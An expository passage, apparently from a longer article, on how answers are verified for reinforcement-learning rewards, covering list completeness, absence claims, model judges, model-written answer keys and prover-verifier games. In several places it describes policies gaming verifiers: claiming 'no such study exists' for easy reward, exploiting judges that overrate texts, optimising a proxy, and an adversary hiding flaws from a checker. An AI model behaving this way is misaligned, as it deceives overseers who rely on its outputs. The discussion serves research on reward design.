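Suppose 20 companies meet the conditions, and an agent lists 8 of them and no others. Its *precision*, the share of listed items that are correct, is 8/8 = 100%. Its *recall*, the share of correct items that it listed, is 8/20 = 40%. A verifier can calculate precision by checking the 8 listed companies, but it can't calculate recall until someone has found all 20.

If precision were the only reward, the safest strategy would be to name just one company. F1 prevents this by combining precision and recall, as it does for shared words in short answers. F2 does the same but gives recall more weight.

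| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct company | 100% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 8 correct companies | 100% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| All 20, plus 20 wrong ones | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All 20 and no others | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

*Harness-1* (2026) uses F2 in its reward for a search agent, along with a fixed penalty for submitting nothing. Computing F2 requires a complete reference list.

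Such lists take a lot of work to prepare. For *DeepSearchQA* (2026), Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues collected 900 questions, many of which ask for a full list. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the expected answer, and the team then resolved any differences. The best agent they tested had an average F1 of 81.9% but answered only 66.1% of the questions exactly right. It missed items on some lists, and on 10.3% of the questions it found everything but added something wrong.

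Completeness is much easier to check when the question names a source. One DeepSearchQA question asks which countries had 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. A program can test every country in the data. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) also relies on bounded data to build reference tables automatically. A second process can rebuild a bounded table, such as one for a sports season, and compare it with the first.

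Without a clear boundary on what belongs in a list, even a careful check can't prove that the list is complete. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted questions from DeepSearchQA and three other datasets to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. They accept a list as complete if a document names all its members or gives their number, or if the question defines a set small enough to check one by one. Otherwise, agents search for further candidates and must confirm or rule out every plausible one. The researchers call this a best-effort judgment. For the DeepSearchQA list questions, about 35% of the facts they recorded were reasons to exclude a candidate.

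Newer agents can do well on these tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.1% of the 71 adapted DeepSearchQA questions exactly right. However, its searches covered only about 76% of the facts needed to support the answers, and it answered 70.4% of the questions correctly without searching. Long lists may still be harder. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), where agents look for academic papers, the best agent's recall was 40.5% when there were 5 to 25 papers to find and 27.8% when there were 151 to 200.

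An agent could at least estimate how much it has missed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SeekerGym* by treating a document as a complete account of its topic. The agent reads the abstract and sends queries to find the remaining passages. At best, agents found 42.5% of the passages in Wikipedia articles and 29.2% in machine learning surveys, although some of the six models tested were old. They also asked the models to estimate the share they had found, then used documents where the true share was known to calculate a margin of error that covers the true share 90% of the time. If a model estimates 80% and the margin is 15 points, the true share should lie between 65% and 95%. The user then knows that some information is missing, but not what it is.

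### Claims that nothing exists

A single page can disprove, but not prove, the claim that no study has compared two treatments. When a search finds nothing, the study may not exist or the agent may have looked in the wrong place. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore don't count a failed search as evidence for including or excluding a candidate.

A failed search can still change the odds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the study exists, and a careful search would find it 90% of the time. After a failed search, the probability that it exists is

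(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

A second, independent search that also failed would reduce this to 1%. But two searches with the same search engine are not independent, because both would miss a study in a database that the engine does not cover.

The tools often make it harder to judge whether a list of results is complete. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that many return only the first page of results, or a limited number, without showing what they left out. An interface that showed "50 of 312 results" would stop an agent from mistaking a partial list for a complete one. It would also help with narrower claims such as "this registry lists no such trial", which an agent can settle by reading every relevant entry.

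Rewarding claims of absence can encourage a policy to give up. If the verifier accepts "no such study exists" whenever its own search fails, the policy can earn full reward on any question whose answer is hard to find. A developer could prevent this by training only on questions already known to have or lack an answer, but establishing that no answer exists takes the same long search.

### Length, delay and taste

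For long texts, Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. In the search experiment described earlier, GLM-4.5 used about 12 tool calls to check one short answer. At that rate, checking a report with 200 claims would take 2,400 calls, and checking a GRPO group of eight such reports would take 19,200.

Checking a random sample of a report's claims takes less work than checking them all. If 10 of 200 claims are false, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 66% of the time. If only one claim is false, the chance is 10%. Sampling gives a fair estimate of the error rate, and a policy that cannot predict which claims the verifier will check cannot deliberately limit its false claims to the unchecked ones. Sampling works less well when a single mistake could ruin the report.

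Small error rates also matter more when answers are long. According to *DeepWideSearch* (2025), the average answer in the benchmark *WideSearch* (2025) is a table with about 450 pieces of information. Under WideSearch's strict scoring, the table fails if any piece is missing, extra or wrong. An agent that got each piece right 99% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect table only 1.1% of the time. Grading errors add up too, because WideSearch's automatic grader matches human graders more than 97.8% of the time, which could still mean up to ten disagreements per table.

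More computing power does not speed up checks that depend on waiting for real-world results. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Training can take thousands of steps, and each step uses rewards for the policy's latest answers, so waiting even a year per step would be impossible. A developer could reward a quicker measure, such as weight after a month, but the policy would then learn to propose diets that change weight after a month. The developer could use results from completed trials immediately, but only for diets that have already been tested.

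Matters of taste are hard to check because people apply different standards. One reader may want a story with a clear ending, while another may prefer an open one. A judge can predict which story most readers will choose, but readers who prefer the other are not wrong. Specifying the audience can remove some of the disagreement.

A policy may also learn to write texts that the judge rates higher than any reader would. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, policies exploited judges that did not write out their reasoning, regardless of the judge's size. Policies trained against judges that did reason wrote texts that the stronger evaluation judge also overrated, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. Using a stronger judge does not solve this problem when there is no agreed standard to test it against.

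### Whether verification is easier in general

Researchers on an online forum about AI alignment have debated how far people can assume that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The common intuition comes from NP, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One participant objected that this makes the claim almost circular, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

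The participant's counterexample was to write a program that halts, that is, eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Several replies pointed out that this comparison is uneven, since the writer needs only one program while the checker has to handle every possible one. In practice, a checker can accept programs that obviously halt, such as those without loops, and ask for a simpler program or a proof in all other cases. Another reply gave the example of checking that a pile of sand is more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take special equipment, but the checker can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, many websites don't let users post HTML, because it is hard to confirm that the code is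 harmless, and accept a simpler format instead.

The original participant answered that the real difficulty is an adversary who wants to deceive the checker and will look for a program that seems obviously safe but is not. A programmer can write secure software with familiar methods, but someone checking a stranger's program has to consider every place where a flaw could be hidden. A critic replied that a second AI system could look for flaws, since a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. But finding and fixing flaws one by one does not prove that none remain.

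This can matter in training even if the policy does not intend to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes any answer that the verifier accepts more likely, including answers that only look right.

Rejecting answers that are hard to check works when a task has many good answers and some are easy to check. The verifier then rejects some valid answers, which mostly slows training and pushes the policy toward simpler solutions. This approach does not work for "list every company", because the complete list is the only right answer and has no simpler version. One commenter in the debate argued that checking such an answer need not take much more work than producing it, because a checker who can produce the full list can compare it with the answer. But checking may not take any less work either.

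A later forum post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the view that checking is generally easy, which would mean that people can delegate most kinds of work. Commenters objected that "easier than solving" does not mean "easy". For a reward, the absolute effort of checking matters. If a task takes 100 hours and a check takes 10, a group of eight rollouts still needs 80 hours of checking.

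### Good judges that write incomplete answer keys

Developers increasingly use language models to write answer keys, tests and rubrics. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that judges single answers well can also write down all the acceptable ones. Each of 240 items had 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged each word separately or listed every word that followed the rule. A program applied the rule to find the correct words. The table gives F1 scores.

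| Model | Judging each word | Listing all the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The models did not need to search for candidates, because all 15 words were in the prompt. Reasoning almost closed the gap, although this result comes from only 120 items. When the models instead wrote the rule as a short Python function and ran it on the words, even the smallest Qwen model scored 0.999.

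Writing tests for a program is harder because the model has to work out what the program should return. Four Qwen2.5 models wrote tests for HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks. Their test suites rejected 94% to 98% of wrong programs, but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. For one model examined more closely, 70% of the suites ran normally but rejected a known correct program because the model had written the wrong expected outputs. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.8's tests much better but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

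Omissions are also hard to find by reviewing the finished key. The researchers took lists of synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones. Two mid-sized Qwen models caught 71% to 86% of the added words but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. To notice that a word is missing, a reviewer has to think of it first. The largest Qwen model restored 37.5% of the missing words, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to each list that was already complete according to WordNet. Some of these may be real synonyms, because WordNet is incomplete.

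Chen and colleagues also trained policies with model-written keys. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with the complete key on a task with a mechanical rule, where the model's key included 93% of the right answers, and 18.5 points lower on the synonym task. Both losses appeared in all six pairs of runs. The 1.9-point figure is more reliable because WordNet also determined the scores in the synonym task.

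A model-written answer key saves effort only if nobody has to confirm that it is right. When the key is a test suite, one way to check it is to run a known correct program and discard the suite if it rejects that program. This reduced the share of correct programs that the suites rejected from 58–92% to about 5%, but only 5% to 39% of the suites survived. A better method keeps the suite and replaces its wrong expected outputs with those of the correct program. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. These suites rejected 3.6% of correct programs written by Qwen models and 7.5% of those from other model families, so some tests depended on details of a particular solution. Both methods need a correct program, so somebody has to solve the task first.

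### Preparing references, splitting tasks and supplying evidence

Developers who prepare a reference list in advance can make it more complete by combining results from several systems. *Table-as-Search* (2026) combines confirmed items from commercial search systems, the researchers' own agents and human experts, and allows later additions. But if the policy finds a correct item that all of these sources missed, it loses reward until somebody updates the list. Preparing a reference in advance also does little for the other limits. Somebody still has to run the trial to prepare a reference for the diet, and a reference short story represents only one writer's taste.

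Splitting a task makes each check smaller. An agent can look for companies one country at a time, perhaps with an official register for each, and a verifier can check a report claim by claim. The developer then has to make sure that the parts cover the whole task and fit together. On Ko-WideSearch, GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for single items but 53.7 for complete table rows. A report can also draw the wrong conclusion from 200 true claims.

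The answerer can sometimes do most of the checker's work by supplying evidence. In the earlier example of two large primes, a computer can quickly confirm the factors once the answerer supplies them. A citation to a page that supports a claim helps in a similar way. For a claim that something does not exist, the best available evidence is usually a record of the searches, which shows where the agent looked but not what it would have found elsewhere.

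### Training for answers that are easy to check

*Prover-verifier games* train a model to write answers that a weaker model can check. The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Anil and colleagues studied such games for neural networks. In the 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, one prover learns to write convincing correct solutions and another learns to write convincing wrong ones. The verifier is trained to tell them apart on problems with known answers.

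Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check, as well as correct, makes them less accurate than those of a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the work between two models. A solver first trains only for correct answers. A translator then learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easy to check, without changing the answer. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translation will be wrong too, though the mistake should be easier to see.

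*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a limit on a verifier's wrong acceptances that holds for every possible prover and an average error rate over a set of tasks. Self-Proving Models, a method from 2025, is meant to provide the first, stronger guarantee, but people have to specify its verifier by hand. Nobody knows how to write such a verifier for "this list is complete" on the open web or for "this is a good story". A verifier trained on solved maths problems might still be useful on tasks without known answers, but its accuracy on those problems would not show how often it was wrong elsewhere.

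### Rewards without a verifier

Some methods replace the verifier with the policy's own probabilities. *DARL* (2026) describes the basic procedure, in which the policy writes its reasoning and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer.

Suppose that, after some reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. An exact-match verifier would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3. VeriFree, one of these methods, gives 0.3 every time. The two rewards are equal on average if there is only one correct answer, but VeriFree's does not depend on which answer the policy writes.

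RLPR, another such method, averages the probabilities of the tokens in the reference answer. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying them gives 0.08 and averaging gives 0.63, so one unexpected word lowers the score less with averaging. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time in tests on general questions, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule-based one.

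These methods remove most of the work of checking, but somebody still has to write the reference answer. They can also give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently, or to a different correct answer such as "Mikis Theodorakis" in the earlier example. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that the experiments with VeriFree and RLPR used reference answers of about ten words. A long report can be excellent without resembling the reference report, so the reasoning behind it might not make the reference any more probable.

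### Effects on tasks outside training

A developer could train only on tasks that are easy to check and hope that the model improves on the rest too, but its performance on the rest could get worse. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded only format and wording constraints, performance on ordinary requests declined.

Training on search can similarly make a model worse at other tasks. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), from Tencent, reports that search training improved its Hunyuan3 model on all five search benchmarks but lowered its scores on 15 of 18 general ones. The biggest drop was 8 points, on a Chinese-language maths benchmark. Many of the tasks that got worse, including maths and code, are easy to check, and the rewards for search came from models trained on preferences, so these results do not show that hard-to-check tasks suffer most. The drops more likely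 came from training on only one kind of task.

To remedy this, Tencent continued the search training while the model also learned from four expert models, in maths, code, logic and science. The model wrote its own answers, and the relevant expert's probabilities provided a training signal for every token. Afterwards, only 4 of the 18 general scores were below their original level, and the model kept most or all of its gains on each search benchmark. Adding general tasks with ordinary rewards was less effective. On BBEH Mini, a reasoning benchmark, the original model scored 40.2%. It scored 35.2% after mixed training with ordinary rewards and 47.9% after training with the experts.

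Learning from expert models in this way does not require a verifier for the student's answers, so it could help preserve skills that are hard to check, such as writing, if a suitable expert exists. Tencent trained its experts in fields where answers can be checked. For writing, a developer would first have to decide which model writes well enough to be the teacher.
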